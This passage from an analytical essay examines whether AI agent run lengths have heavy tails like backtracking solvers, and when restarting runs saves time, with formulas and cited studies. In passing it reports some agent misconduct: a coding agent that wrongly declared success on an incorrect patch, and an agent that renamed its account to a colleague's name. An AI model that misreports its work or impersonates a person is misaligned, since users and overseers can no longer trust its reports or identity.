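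The totals show that the tail must fall faster beyond 250 calls than it does below that. The 948,400 sessions made 11.69 million calls, of which the busiest 5%, about 47,400 sessions, made 6.6 million. Four-fifths of these busiest sessions made between 76 and 250 calls each, so together they made at least 2.9 million. That leaves at most 3.7 million for the busiest 1%, an average of about 390 each, compared with about 960 if the tail had continued at the same rate. With nearly 9,500 sessions in that group, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two-week window may be partly responsible, since it cuts off any session that started earlier or continued afterwards.

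Published session durations are less useful. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 36 minutes among Claude Code users in one lab, with a tail beyond 2.6 hours, whereas the median Copilot session lasted 4.2 minutes. Much of that difference could be idle time, which far exceeds working time both in TraceLab and in the production logs that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses.

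*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of Codex, adds up each person's agent time over a day instead of measuring individual runs. It excludes gaps of more than 30 minutes, which removes most of the idle time. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent time on 11 June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. Daily totals can exceed 24 hours because overlapping runs are counted separately, and 28.6% of OpenAI's users had at least five agents running at once at some point during the week. These figures measure how much agent use varies between people, which matters when interpreting any log that combines many users.

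### Repeated runs on benchmarks

Benchmarks let researchers hold the task fixed. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Two runs of the same issue could differ by a factor of up to 30 in total tokens. That figure alone is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because it is the extreme among 4,000 groups of four runs. On average, the highest token count in a group was only about twice the lowest.

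A factor of 2 is small. If run lengths were exponential, the longest of four runs would typically be about ten times the shortest, and only about 3% of groups would have a ratio of 2 or less. If they followed a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the median ratio would be e^(1.58/α), because the logarithm of the ratio is distributed like the largest of three exponential variables with rate α. The median would be about 29 for α = 0.47, the exponent that Gomes and colleagues estimated for the 11-by-11 grid. The largest difference between agents' runs is therefore about the same as the typical difference under such a power law. Because of re-reading, the numbers of steps probably differ by even less than the token counts.

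This is good evidence against an exponent like the solvers', but it doesn't exclude every power law. The largest of four draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 3 is also, on average, twice the smallest. About one group in 9,000 would have a ratio above 30, so one such group among 4,000 would not be surprising. Very long runs would be rare under such a power law. The factor of 30 could equally come from an unusually short run, for example one in which the agent crashed or gave up immediately.

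Issues that used more tokens on average also varied more between runs, and the issue that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Failure accounts for part of the difference between issues. All eight models used more tokens on the 100 issues that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Among the four runs on a single issue, success was less closely tied to length. Accuracy was lowest for the run that used the fewest tokens, rose slightly for the next and then levelled off.

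Run lengths on the same tasks can have a short or a very long tail depending on the model's settings. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two open models inside Claude Code on five benchmarks, with and without explicit reasoning before each action. On a set of data-analytics tasks, Gemma with reasoning took 18.0 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 15.3. Without reasoning, it took 108.8 steps, with a standard deviation of 178.7 and a maximum of 786. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so relative to the mean, run lengths varied less than an exponential with reasoning and considerably more without it. The longest runs came mostly from a loop of failing edits.

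Runs can be long on average without having a long tail. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Qwen without reasoning averaged 62.4 steps, but its runs were consistently long, without a few extreme ones. Yuan and colleagues also found that the amount of context accumulated varied less between runs than the number of steps did. In the data-analytics runs without reasoning, the longest run had 7.2 times the mean number of steps, while the largest context was 2.8 times the mean context size.

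The clearest evidence against a heavy tail comes from the main corpus in *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 67,074 runs on 6,306 software issues, all using the Qwen3-Coder model and the OpenHands agent framework. The paper measures run length in transcript tokens, counting each message once rather than every time the model re-reads it, so length should be roughly proportional to the number of steps. Nearly all runs were still active at 20,000 tokens, 93% at 30,000, 69% at 40,000 and 23% at 60,000.

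About 7% of runs therefore ended between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. Of those that reached 30,000, 26% ended before 40,000. Of those that reached 40,000, two-thirds ended before 60,000, which is equivalent to 42% of the remaining runs ending in each 10,000-token interval. The hazard rises throughout this range. A Weibull distribution fitted through any two of these points has a shape parameter of at least 3.4, whereas a heavy tail requires one below 1.

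A likely reason is that an agent working on a software issue has to find the relevant code, change it and test the change before it can reasonably stop. At 20,000 tokens, 87.5% of runs had executed a test, but only 32.8% had made an edit that Srinivasan and colleagues could detect. The corpus has no group of very short runs like the half of runs on the 11-by-11 grid that finished with at most one backtrack. The unsolvable quasigroup problems also lacked such a group, and they had no heavy tail.

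Still, these numbers describe the bulk of the distribution better than its tail. A lognormal with a median of 47,000 tokens and a log standard deviation of 0.31 fits all three percentages to within a couple of points, and every lognormal is heavy-tailed in the broad sense. Its hazard rises until about 107,000 tokens, when only one run in 200 is left, so detecting the later fall would take measurements beyond that point. Such a tail would have little practical importance, because only one run in a thousand would exceed 125,000 tokens, less than three times the median. But the percentages only cover runs up to 60,000 tokens, so the last 1% could be much longer than this lognormal predicts.

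### Pooling and limits

The logs of everyday use and the benchmark results could both be misleading, for different reasons. The logs combine requests of many kinds from many people. Suppose that each kind of request has its own hazard h(t). The pooled hazard is the average of these hazards among the runs still going, and it changes at the rate

d(pooled hazard)/dt = average of dh/dt − variance of h,

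with both terms on the right taken over the runs still going. The variance appears because runs with a high hazard leave the pool sooner. In the first section's example, half the tasks had a hazard of 10% per step and half had 1%. The variance is 0.045², or about 0.002, so the pooled hazard starts to fall by 0.2 percentage points per step although neither of the two hazards changes.

With enough variety, pooling can even produce an exact power-law tail. If each session has a constant hazard and these hazards follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the pooled survival function is

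S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a),

which behaves like a Pareto tail with exponent a once t is well above b. Applied to tool calls per session in TraceLab, a = 1.28 and b = 35 reproduce the median of 25 and the 90th percentile of 176. They predict a 99th percentile of about 1,250, much closer to the observed 1,438 than the lognormal's 864. A model in which no individual session has a heavy tail therefore explains the heaviest tail in the table above better than the lognormal does. That doesn't make the model true, but it means that the session data give no reason to think that agents behave like backtracking solvers.

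The usage data contain the variety that this explanation requires. Liu and colleagues divided Copilot's users into five types, whose averages ranged from 23,000 to 1.1 million tokens per turn. Sessions also contained more model calls at weekends than on weekdays. In the Codex data, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take an experienced person over an hour.

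Sorting tasks by how hard they look to people would remove only part of the variation, because an agent can still take a long time on a task that looks easy. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between agents' token use and experts' estimates of how long each issue would take a person. Agents used more tokens on 6.7% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes than on the average issue rated at over an hour.

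Pooling can't explain the rising hazard in Srinivasan and colleagues' corpus, because in the formula, differences between tasks always push the pooled hazard downwards. If the pooled hazard rises anyway, the hazards for individual tasks must be rising even faster on average, at least over that range of lengths. The pooled benchmark figures are therefore stronger evidence against a heavy tail than the pooled logs are for one.

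Limits on run length have the opposite effect, because an analysis that treats stopped runs as complete can make a flat or falling hazard appear to rise. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of finishing at every step and the framework stops every run at step 100. About 37% of runs reach the limit, and all of them appear to end at that step. If some runs add more tokens per step than others, they reach the limit at different token counts, and the hazard measured by transcript length climbs over a broad range. A limit would also reduce the differences between repeated runs, including the ratios that Bai and colleagues measured.

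A limit probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the main corpus, because very few runs ended before 20,000 tokens. If the hazard had been constant at the level seen between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens, about 45% of runs would have ended by 20,000. But a limit could explain much of the steep fall between 40,000 and 60,000 tokens, where it would matter most for judging the tail.

Everyday use has no uniform time limit, but users and agents both cut runs short. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Both shares are many times larger than the top 0.1% of turns, so interruptions could noticeably thin the tail. Suppose 0.1% of new users' turns run past 45 minutes, and one in 50 of the turns they interrupt would otherwise have done so. Without interruptions, the share past 45 minutes would double to 0.2%. Claude also stops to ask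 questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question ends a turn, so one long piece of work may appear in the logs as several short turns.

### What a proper test would need

A test comparable to the quasigroup experiments would run one agent on one task thousands of times, with the same starting files, model, settings and tools. It would count steps, set any step limit far above the typical run length, and record whether each run ended because the agent declared the work finished, gave up, asked a question, crashed or reached the limit. None of the datasets above has this design. The main corpus of Srinivasan and colleagues has the most repetitions, about ten runs per issue.

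Ten runs can't show what happens in the longest 1%, because there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of them belongs to that group. The standard error of a Hill estimate of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of runs in the tail, so measuring α to within 10% takes 100 runs in the tail. If the tail is the longest 1%, that means 10,000 runs on one task, the number Gomes and colleagues used. At $1.01 each, the average cost of a request in TraceLab, these runs would cost about $10,000 per task. Treating the longest 10% as the tail would cut the cost to about $1,000, but it risks fitting a power law to the part of the curve where several distributions look alike.

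The analysis would also have to account for the runs that a limit stopped. The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each stopped run as surviving until it was stopped and then removes it from the calculation. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish within 100 steps, a limit stops another 20 at step 100, and half of the remaining 20 finish before step 200. The estimated survival at step 200 is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Leaving out the 20 stopped runs would give 10/80, or 12.5%. The method assumes that the stopped runs would have gone on like the others. This assumption holds reasonably well for runs stopped by a fixed limit, but not for those a user interrupts because the agent seems stuck.

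Researchers would need to test several tasks, since the solver experiments found heavy tails on some instances and none on others. A sensible selection would include tasks the agent nearly always solves, tasks it solves about half the time and tasks it never solves. For each task, researchers would compare a power law with a lognormal, a Weibull and a mixture of exponentials, and check whether the best fit still holds for runs longer than those used to fit it. Hoos's objection to the early solver results also applies here, because a curve can look straight over one or two orders of magnitude and then drop.

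Existing corpora would support a weaker but much cheaper test, which is to count how often a task's longest run is more than twice as long as its second longest. If the runs of each task follow a Pareto distribution, this happens with probability 2^(−α), whatever the task's typical run length. With α = 1.5, that would be 35% of tasks. With ten runs per task, exponential lengths would give 18%, and a rising hazard would give less. The test compares only runs of the same task, so differences between tasks can't create the effect. Several thousand tasks would be enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point. The test would only describe roughly the longest tenth of runs, and researchers would first have to exclude tasks where a limit stopped the longest run or allow for the missing length.

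## What makes some agent runs so long, and is it like backtracking?

An agent's run can become very long without anything like a solver's search tree. Some runs may have a lower chance of stopping than others. Repeated failures add steps, re-reading the context multiplies tokens, and slow tools add minutes. Because these causes affect different measures of length, the same set of runs can have a heavy tail in one measure but not another.

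### Runs with different chances of stopping

Suppose each run has its own constant chance p of ending at any step, so that it lasts more than n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. If f(p) is the density of p across runs, the share of all runs that last more than n steps is

S(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp.

When n is large, almost all the surviving runs have a very small p, so the tail depends only on the shape of f near zero. Let f(p) be close to c·p^(α−1) there. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and substituting u = np gives

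S(n) ≈ ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) · c(u/n)^(α−1) · du/n = c·Γ(α)·n^(−α),

where Γ(α), the integral of u^(α−1)e^(−u), is a constant. This is a power-law tail with exponent α, although every individual run has a constant hazard. As a check, if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then c and α are both 1 and the formula gives 1/n. The exact integral is 1/(n + 1).

The gamma mixture that fitted TraceLab's sessions is one case of this result. Any other density with the same shape near zero would also work, but some runs must have a p arbitrarily close to zero. If p is uniform but never below 0.1%, the share of runs longer than 100 steps falls only from 1% to 0.9%, but the share longer than 10,000 steps falls from one in 10,000 to about five in a billion.

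*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) proves the result for single replies from chat models, where each step is one token. It also includes an experiment with the repetition that agent studies lack, using 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. An exponential distribution of reply lengths passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for 10.7% of the prompts, a Weibull for 19.0% and a lognormal for 60.3%. A log-t distribution fit best, passing for 93.1%. In a log-t distribution, the logarithm of the length follows Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal.

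These results are good evidence that the lengths of replies to one prompt rarely follow an exponential distribution, but weaker evidence for the theorem. A log-t tail falls more slowly than any power law, so it isn't the shape the theorem predicts, and 100 replies can't show what happens beyond the 99th percentile. The proof also assumes that each reply's chance of stopping is fixed from the beginning. In the paper's example, a model almost never stops in the middle of a JSON object (a block of structured data), so its chance of stopping changes during the reply. The tails are also fairly modest. The longest tenth of replies contained 35.7% of all tokens, compared with 33% for an exponential distribution.

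The experiment concerns chat replies, not agent runs. An agent's individual replies are short, with a median of 214 tokens in TraceLab, so variation in their length explains little about why some runs take hundreds of steps. The same mechanism could still apply to steps if an early decision, such as rewriting a module instead of changing one line, set the chance of stopping for the rest of the run. Nobody seems to have tested this. It can't fully explain run lengths on the software issues that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, where the hazard rose instead of falling.

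### Re-reading the context

Tokens can have a heavy tail even if steps don't. If every step adds k tokens and the model re-reads everything before it, a run of n steps reads about kn²/2 tokens. With an exponential tail in steps, S(n) = e^(−λn), the chance of reading more than x tokens is

P(kn²/2 > x) = P(n > √(2x/k)) = exp(−λ√(2x/k)).

This is a Weibull distribution with shape 1/2. With a median of 20 steps and 1,000 new tokens per step, the 99th percentile is 133 steps (6.6 times the median) but about 8.9 million tokens read (42 times the median). About 3% of runs last longer than 100 steps, and they account for 14% of all steps and a third of all tokens read.

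Compaction limits the effect. In TraceLab, steps that increased the context added an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens. At that rate, Codex would take some 130 steps to reach about 230,000 tokens, and Claude Code would take about 500 steps to reach about 900,000, the largest contexts commonly seen in their respective logs. Beyond those lengths, the tail becomes exponential again. Only 9.7% of sessions compacted their context, so most stayed within the range where the squared cost applies.

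Removing context can make an agent run more expensive. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to diagnose the gaps and reread the missing material.

Re-reading has much less effect on time. When Yuan and colleagues kept the whole history in the graphics processors' memory, the models spent 91% to 98.6% of their time generating text and the rest reading. When too many agents shared the memory, the share of input the system could reuse fell from about 98% to between 16% and 26%, and each agent generated text up to two-thirds more slowly. A run can therefore also take longer because other people's runs are using the same memory.

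### Loops and repeated failures

In the setting that produced Yuan and colleagues' longest runs, Gemma without explicit reasoning attempted 2,757 edits, and 95.4% of them failed. It typically tried to change a file, got an error and tried again without fixing the cause.

A low success rate alone does not produce a heavy tail. If every edit had an independent 4.6% chance of success, an agent would need 22 attempts on average, and fewer than 1% of agents would need more than 100. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, found that after an error, weaker models avoided an identical repeat only 35.7% of the time. If that rate stayed constant, about 1% of loops would reach ten repeats, and almost none would reach a hundred.

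The tail becomes heavy if the chance of escape falls as the loop continues. If the chance after k repeats is a/k, which is the hazard of a Pareto distribution, the loop's length has a power-law tail with exponent a. If the chance falls faster than that, some loops may never end. For example, if it starts at one half and halves after every repeat, 29% of loops would continue forever unless a limit stopped them.

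There is some evidence that the hazard falls. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised a text until it met exact constraints, such as a set length. Among attempts that had not succeeded after four revisions, those with more repeated outputs had lower odds of succeeding in the next four, even after adjustment for their state at that point. The paper reports this as an association, which could arise because some attempts were harder from the start. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) found large differences between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62% of its loops on easy tasks, but no model recovered from more than 12% on hard ones. Such differences also produce a falling hazard, through the mixture described above.

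*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) suggests why the chance of escape might fall within a single run. An agent's program normally keeps a failed call and its error message in the context. Gumaan tested six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on calls that were bound to fail. Keeping the failed call in the context raised the probability of repeating it, among four candidate actions, from 0.06 to 0.54. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, apparently because the models tend to copy text that is already in the context. Each repeat adds another copy, and Gumaan cites earlier work in which sentences became more likely with every repetition. It is an open question whether the effect is as strong in the much larger models that run commercial agents.

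*DeLoop*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), seems to show the opposite. It defines a loop as a tool call repeated with identical arguments that returns the same result. Qwen3-8B, an open model, repeated the latest call in 48.8% of samples when the record of that call was deleted from its context, and in 3.3% when the record was kept. The two experiments used different kinds of calls. Gumaan made up wrong calls that the models were unlikely to choose, so recording one mainly drew attention to it. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had already chosen, so deleting the record of one put the agent back in the situation where it had chosen that call.

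This matters for long runs because compaction deletes records. On a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when it had to summarise everything beyond 4,096 tokens. Keeping a list of past calls in the summary hardly helped. The 4,096-token threshold is tiny compared with those of commercial agents, but a run long enough to need compaction may still become more likely to loop, which would make it even longer.

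Chen and colleagues also found that looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average than other runs. Some of that difference is inevitable, since a longer run has more chances to loop. Their training experiment gives better evidence that loops make runs longer. After they trained the model to avoid loops, only 6.1% of runs contained one and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7, while the success rate barely changed. The trained model may also have learned to stop sooner, because it took far fewer steps than the original did even with its full history.

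Many long failures involve no exact repetition. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on SWE-bench and found that failed runs were longer on average for all of them. On the Verified tasks, OpenHands averaged 99 recorded events (thoughts, actions and results) in failed runs and 54 in successful ones. In one case, two of the agents, OpenHands and Prometheus, misdiagnosed an error in a mathematics library. OpenHands then tried to patch a series of increasingly unrelated errors that its own changes had caused. Prometheus went through several iterations without reconsidering its diagnosis.

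The lengths of OpenHands' failed runs still varied less than an exponential distribution would predict, with a standard deviation of 81 events. But its longest runs all stopped at 295 to 297 events, whether they succeeded or failed and on both sets of tasks, which looks like the effect of a limit. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands also flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. If it ends those runs, that could be one reason the corpora collected with OpenHands show so little sign of a heavy tail.

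### Slow tools

A run with an ordinary number of steps can last for hours if one of its tools is slow. In TraceLab, calls longer than a minute took 85% of all tool time. Their share of the time was larger in Claude Code (92%, from 4.9% of calls) than in Codex (61%, from 3.1% of calls). Across both agents, the median call took 0.3 seconds and the 99th percentile was 3.6 minutes. An exponential distribution with the same median would have a 99th percentile of 2 seconds. A lognormal fitted to the median and the 90th percentile (13.6 seconds) would have a 99th percentile of about 5 minutes, so the tail is long but somewhat lighter than lognormal.

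When individual calls have a heavy tail, a very long total usually comes from a single call. For N independent calls and a large x,

P(X₁ + … + X_N > x) ≈ N · P(X > x).

The total exceeds x about as often as at least one call exceeds x by itself. With an exponential distribution, by contrast, a very long total usually requires many longer-than-average calls. This helps explain why tool time per request has a much longer tail than the number of calls per request.

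Some of these slow calls are really waits for a person or a subagent. Zhu and colleagues found that the slowest types in Claude Code included questions to the user and calls that start a subagent, which contain a whole run inside one step. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on general research tasks, the average subagent call took between 5 and 15 minutes, depending on the model. Codex moves slow commands into the background and checks on them with further tool calls, so a slow test suite can also add to the number of steps.

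### How far the comparison with backtracking holds

Agents and backtracking solvers can both lose a lot of time to an early mistake. A solver filling in a Latin square, for example, may misplace one symbol and discover the problem much later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the errors' effects usually became visible only after most of the run had passed.

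The differences probably matter more. No experiment appears to have varied any of them and measured the tail of agents' run lengths, so their effects below are inferences from the models above and the solver research.

**Agent runs probably have a lighter tail than solver runs because a wrong choice wastes less work.** The power law for solvers depends on subtrees that take exponential time to search, but an agent that pursues a wrong diagnosis for 30 steps normally loses about 30 steps, plus those needed to repair the damage. If the probability of a detour falls exponentially with its length, and the steps lost are proportional to that length, the tail is exponential in steps. It is Weibull in tokens because the agent re-reads its context at each step.

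Repairs that create new errors, as in the mathematics library, may be an exception. Suppose each fix introduces a random number of new errors, averaging m. If m is exactly 1, the total number of fixes has a power-law tail with exponent 0.5, the same as the random walk in the first section. If m is 0.9 and the number of new errors follows a Poisson distribution, an agent needs 10 fixes on average, but the tail looks like a power law up to around 200 fixes, where it bends downwards. This would produce a heavy tail over the range that matters in practice, without any exponential search. Nobody seems to have measured m for a coding agent.

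**Runs can end before the task is solved, which also makes the tail lighter.** Unlike a complete solver, an agent can give up, hit a limit or wrongly declare success. OpenHands wrongly declared success in the mathematics example, when it submitted an incorrect patch after its own tests had passed. Runs can also end by accident. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program had then issued an answer that no agent had written.

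If these endings have a constant combined chance g at every step, independent of the agent's progress, they multiply the survival function by (1 − g)^t, which turns any power law into an exponential tail. For example, if S(t) = t^(−0.5), about 3% of runs last longer than 1,000 steps. Adding a g of 1% reduces that share to roughly one in 700,000.

The weak point is the assumption that g stays constant. Agents that are getting nowhere don't seem especially likely to give up. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task, which would explain why they use more tokens on issues they fail to solve. If g is close to zero in stuck runs, it does little to shorten the tail. Unsolvable tasks could then produce the longest runs, whereas unsolvable instances produced no heavy tail in solvers.

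**The tail is probably heavier because agents don't always fully undo their mistakes.** When a solver backtracks, it restores the earlier state exactly and still knows which branch failed. An agent's mistakes can remain in its files, in its context and in other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, without ever changing the name back.

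Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A solver avoids this because it removes the failed option before continuing. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call and retrying from the original context made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because it also deleted the only evidence that the call had failed.

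In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) tries to measure how much harm a failed attempt does when it stays in the context. In Yang's model, a failed attempt raises the error rate of the next one, and a fit to SWE-bench Verified data gives a 7.1-fold increase. The evidence is that 81.2% of tasks were solved within three attempts, while 98.6% would have been solved if attempts were independent and every task had the same success rate. But differences in task difficulty could produce the same gap. If 73% of tasks were always solved and each attempt at the rest had an 11% chance of success, three independent attempts would also solve about 81%.

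**The lack of a systematic search probably makes the tail heavier too.** A complete solver never repeats itself, so its run time has an upper bound, however large. An agent can try the same thing indefinitely unless a limit or its own judgement stops it. In principle, an agent can do better than a simple solver by using an error message to go straight back to the decision that caused the error, much as Relsat does. But in 72% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

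Agent runs may therefore resemble local search more than backtracking. A coding agent usually has a complete but faulty program and changes it a little at a time, and it can return to a state it has already visited. Kroc, Sabharwal and Selman found a power-law tail in local search only when the solver made few random moves. If agents behave the same way, the length of their longest runs should depend strongly on how random their choices are, and an agent that always picks the most probable action would be the most likely to get stuck.

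## When does restarting save time?

If an early mistake can trap a run for hundreds of steps, the obvious remedy is to abandon the run at some *cut-off* and start a new one. This discards the run's progress, and the abandoned run might have finished one step later. If a new run takes no time to set up and doesn't depend on the old one, the distribution of run lengths alone determines whether restarting saves time on average.

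### The restart formula

Let T be the length of a run that nobody interrupts, μ its mean, and F(c) = 1 − S(c) the chance that it finishes by the cut-off c. Each attempt costs min(T, c) steps. With probability S(c) it fails, and the process begins again with the same expected total, M(c), still to come. Therefore

M(c) = E[min(T, c)] + S(c)·M(c), which gives M(c) = E[min(T, c)] / F(c).

The numerator is the average cost of one attempt, and 1/F(c) is the average number of attempts.

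An uninterrupted run also costs min(T, c) steps up to the cut-off. With probability S(c) it then needs a further R(c) = E[T − c | T > c] steps on average. Combining this with the formula for M(c) gives

μ − M(c) = [S(c)/F(c)] · [R(c) − μ].

Here S(c)/F(c) is the average number of restarts, and each one saves R(c) − μ steps on average. Restarting at c therefore saves time on average exactly when the expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a fresh run, a condition that Lorenz credits to van Moorsel and Wolter. Eliazar and Reuveni (2020) point out in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* that if μ is infinite, any cut-off that some runs can meet reduces the expected time, because M(c) is then finite.

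Restarts can save a lot of time even without a heavy tail. Suppose half the runs on a task take 10 steps and half take 1,000, so the mean is 505 and no run goes beyond 1,000. If runs still unfinished at step 10 are restarted, every attempt takes 10 steps and half of them succeed, so the mean falls to 10/0.5, or 20. This helps because an unfinished run at step 10 has 990 steps to go, while a fresh one takes 505 on average. Later cut-offs help less. The mean is 110 with a cut-off of 100, and it is back to 505 with a cut-off of 495, because an unfinished run then has as many steps to go as a fresh one takes on average. With a cut-off of 9, no run ever finishes.

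Restarting a memoryless process neither saves nor loses time on average, because its expected remaining time always equals its mean completion time, μ. Eliazar and Reuveni show that this holds at every cut-off only for the exponential distribution.

If every run takes between 50 and 60 steps, restarting can only add time. With a cut-off of 20 steps, the task never finishes. If the lengths are spread evenly over that range, a cut-off of 55 nearly doubles the mean, from 55 to 107.5, because half the attempts are stopped within five steps of finishing. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, use evenly spread run times as their example of when it is best to let the run finish. Letting the run finish is also best whenever the hazard rises throughout a run, as it did over the measured range in the largest corpus of repeated agent runs.

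Some cut-off must help if the median completion time is less than half the mean. A cut-off at the median succeeds half the time, so restarting there takes at most twice the median on average, which in this case is less than μ. Lorenz gives this test, and Eliazar and Reuveni prove that a standard deviation larger than the mean is also sufficient. A cut-off can help even when a distribution fails both tests. Lorenz proves that every lognormal distribution has a cut-off that helps, but the saving is marginal when the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is below about 0.8.

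### Finding the best cut-off

At the best cut-off, the derivative of M(c) is zero. The derivative of E[min(T, c)] is S(c) and that of F(c) is the density f(c), so

M(c) = S(c)/f(c) = 1/h(c).

A run is worth continuing while its chance of finishing at the next step is above 1/M, the average rate at which the restarted process finishes. Once that chance falls below 1/M permanently, a new run is expected to finish sooner.

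The table below applies the formula to the four distributions from the first section, all with a median of 20 steps.

| Distribution | Mean without restarts | Best cut-off | Mean with that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 29 | makes no difference | 29 |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 83 | 1 | 6 |
| Lognormal | 62 | 7 | 25 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 38 | 43 | 29 |

After 100 steps, the three heavy-tailed distributions gave almost the same forecast of the remaining time, but their best cut-offs range from 1 to 43 steps. The best cut-off depends on how many runs finish early, and the tail contains very little information about that. The Weibull result is also unrealistic. Its hazard is infinite at the start, so under the formula a shorter cut-off is always better, but no real solver or agent finishes instantly. Lorenz and Nickerl had the same problem with solver data, so they shifted the fitted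 curves to the right to allow for a minimum run time.

### How much solvers gained

Gomes and colleagues tested a range of cut-offs on their large logistics planning problem. For each cut-off, they ran the restart strategy 100 times and averaged the total number of backtracks. When few attempts succeed, nearly all run until the cut-off, so the formula reduces to roughly c/F(c).

| Cut-off (backtracks) | Share of attempts that succeed | Cut-off divided by that share | Measured mean cost |
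|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,000 | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,778 | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,286 | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,889 | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 400,000 | 307,550 |

For cut-offs of 16 and 250, the approximation is within 5% of the measured value. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 10% here, so closer agreement could not be expected. For a cut-off of 128,000, the approximation is too high because almost a third of the attempts finished before reaching the cut-off.

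Raising the cut-off from 16 to 250 backtracks lets each attempt run almost 16 times as long but only doubles its chance of success. The hazard rule also favors a cut-off of 16. Between 8 and 16 backtracks, about 0.09% of runs finished per backtrack, which is above the threshold of 1/1,861, or 0.054%. Between 16 and 32, the rate fell below the threshold, to 0.03%.

The choice of cut-off mattered much less on a scheduling problem for a 16-team sports league. With cut-offs between 200 and a million backtracks, the search took an average of 0.7 million to 2.5 million backtracks in total. The measured success rate was slightly lower at a cut-off of 100,000 than at 50,000, which can only be sampling error, so the best cut-off is uncertain.

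Restarts cut the solving time for the logistics problem from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. With restarts, a circuit-design problem that the original solver had failed to solve in 24 hours took 165 seconds. The gain was small on a planning problem about stacking blocks (30 minutes to 23), where Gomes and colleagues found no evidence of a heavy tail. Each baseline is a single run of the non-random solver, which may have been unusually fast or slow, so the ratios are less precise than the figures in the table.

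### From a power law to a geometric tail

With a cut-off of c, a process that is still going after s steps must have failed ⌊s/c⌋ complete attempts, where ⌊s/c⌋ is s/c rounded down. The attempts are independent, so

P(total > s) ≤ S(c)^⌊s/c⌋.

This bound falls by the same factor every c steps, so the tail is geometric whatever the distribution of T. Restarting keeps any single run from reaching the range where the power law would matter.

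For example, if the probability that a run lasts more than t steps is S(t) = t^(−0.5) for t above 1, then 1% of uninterrupted runs last more than 10,000 steps and the mean is infinite. Half the runs finish within 4 steps. If every unfinished run is restarted after 4 steps, the number of unfinished tasks halves every 4 steps, and only about one in 34 million takes more than 100. An attempt takes 3 steps on average and succeeds half the time, so the mean completion time with restarts is 6 steps.

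Gomes and colleagues observed this change on a 20-by-20 Latin square with 5% of its cells filled in. Without restarts, about 70% of runs had not found a solution after 300 backtracks. With a restart every 4 backtracks, the failure rate after 300 backtracks was about 0.01%. Since 300 backtracks allow 75 attempts, the bound implies that roughly 12% of attempts succeeded within 4 backtracks.

### When nobody knows the distribution

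Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when the distribution of completion times is known, the best possible strategy is to restart always after the same fixed cut-off. Ashur and Har-Peled give a short version of the argument. Nothing from a failed run carries over to the next, and the failure adds no information about a distribution that is already known. Each run starts from the same situation, so the best cut-off is the same each time.

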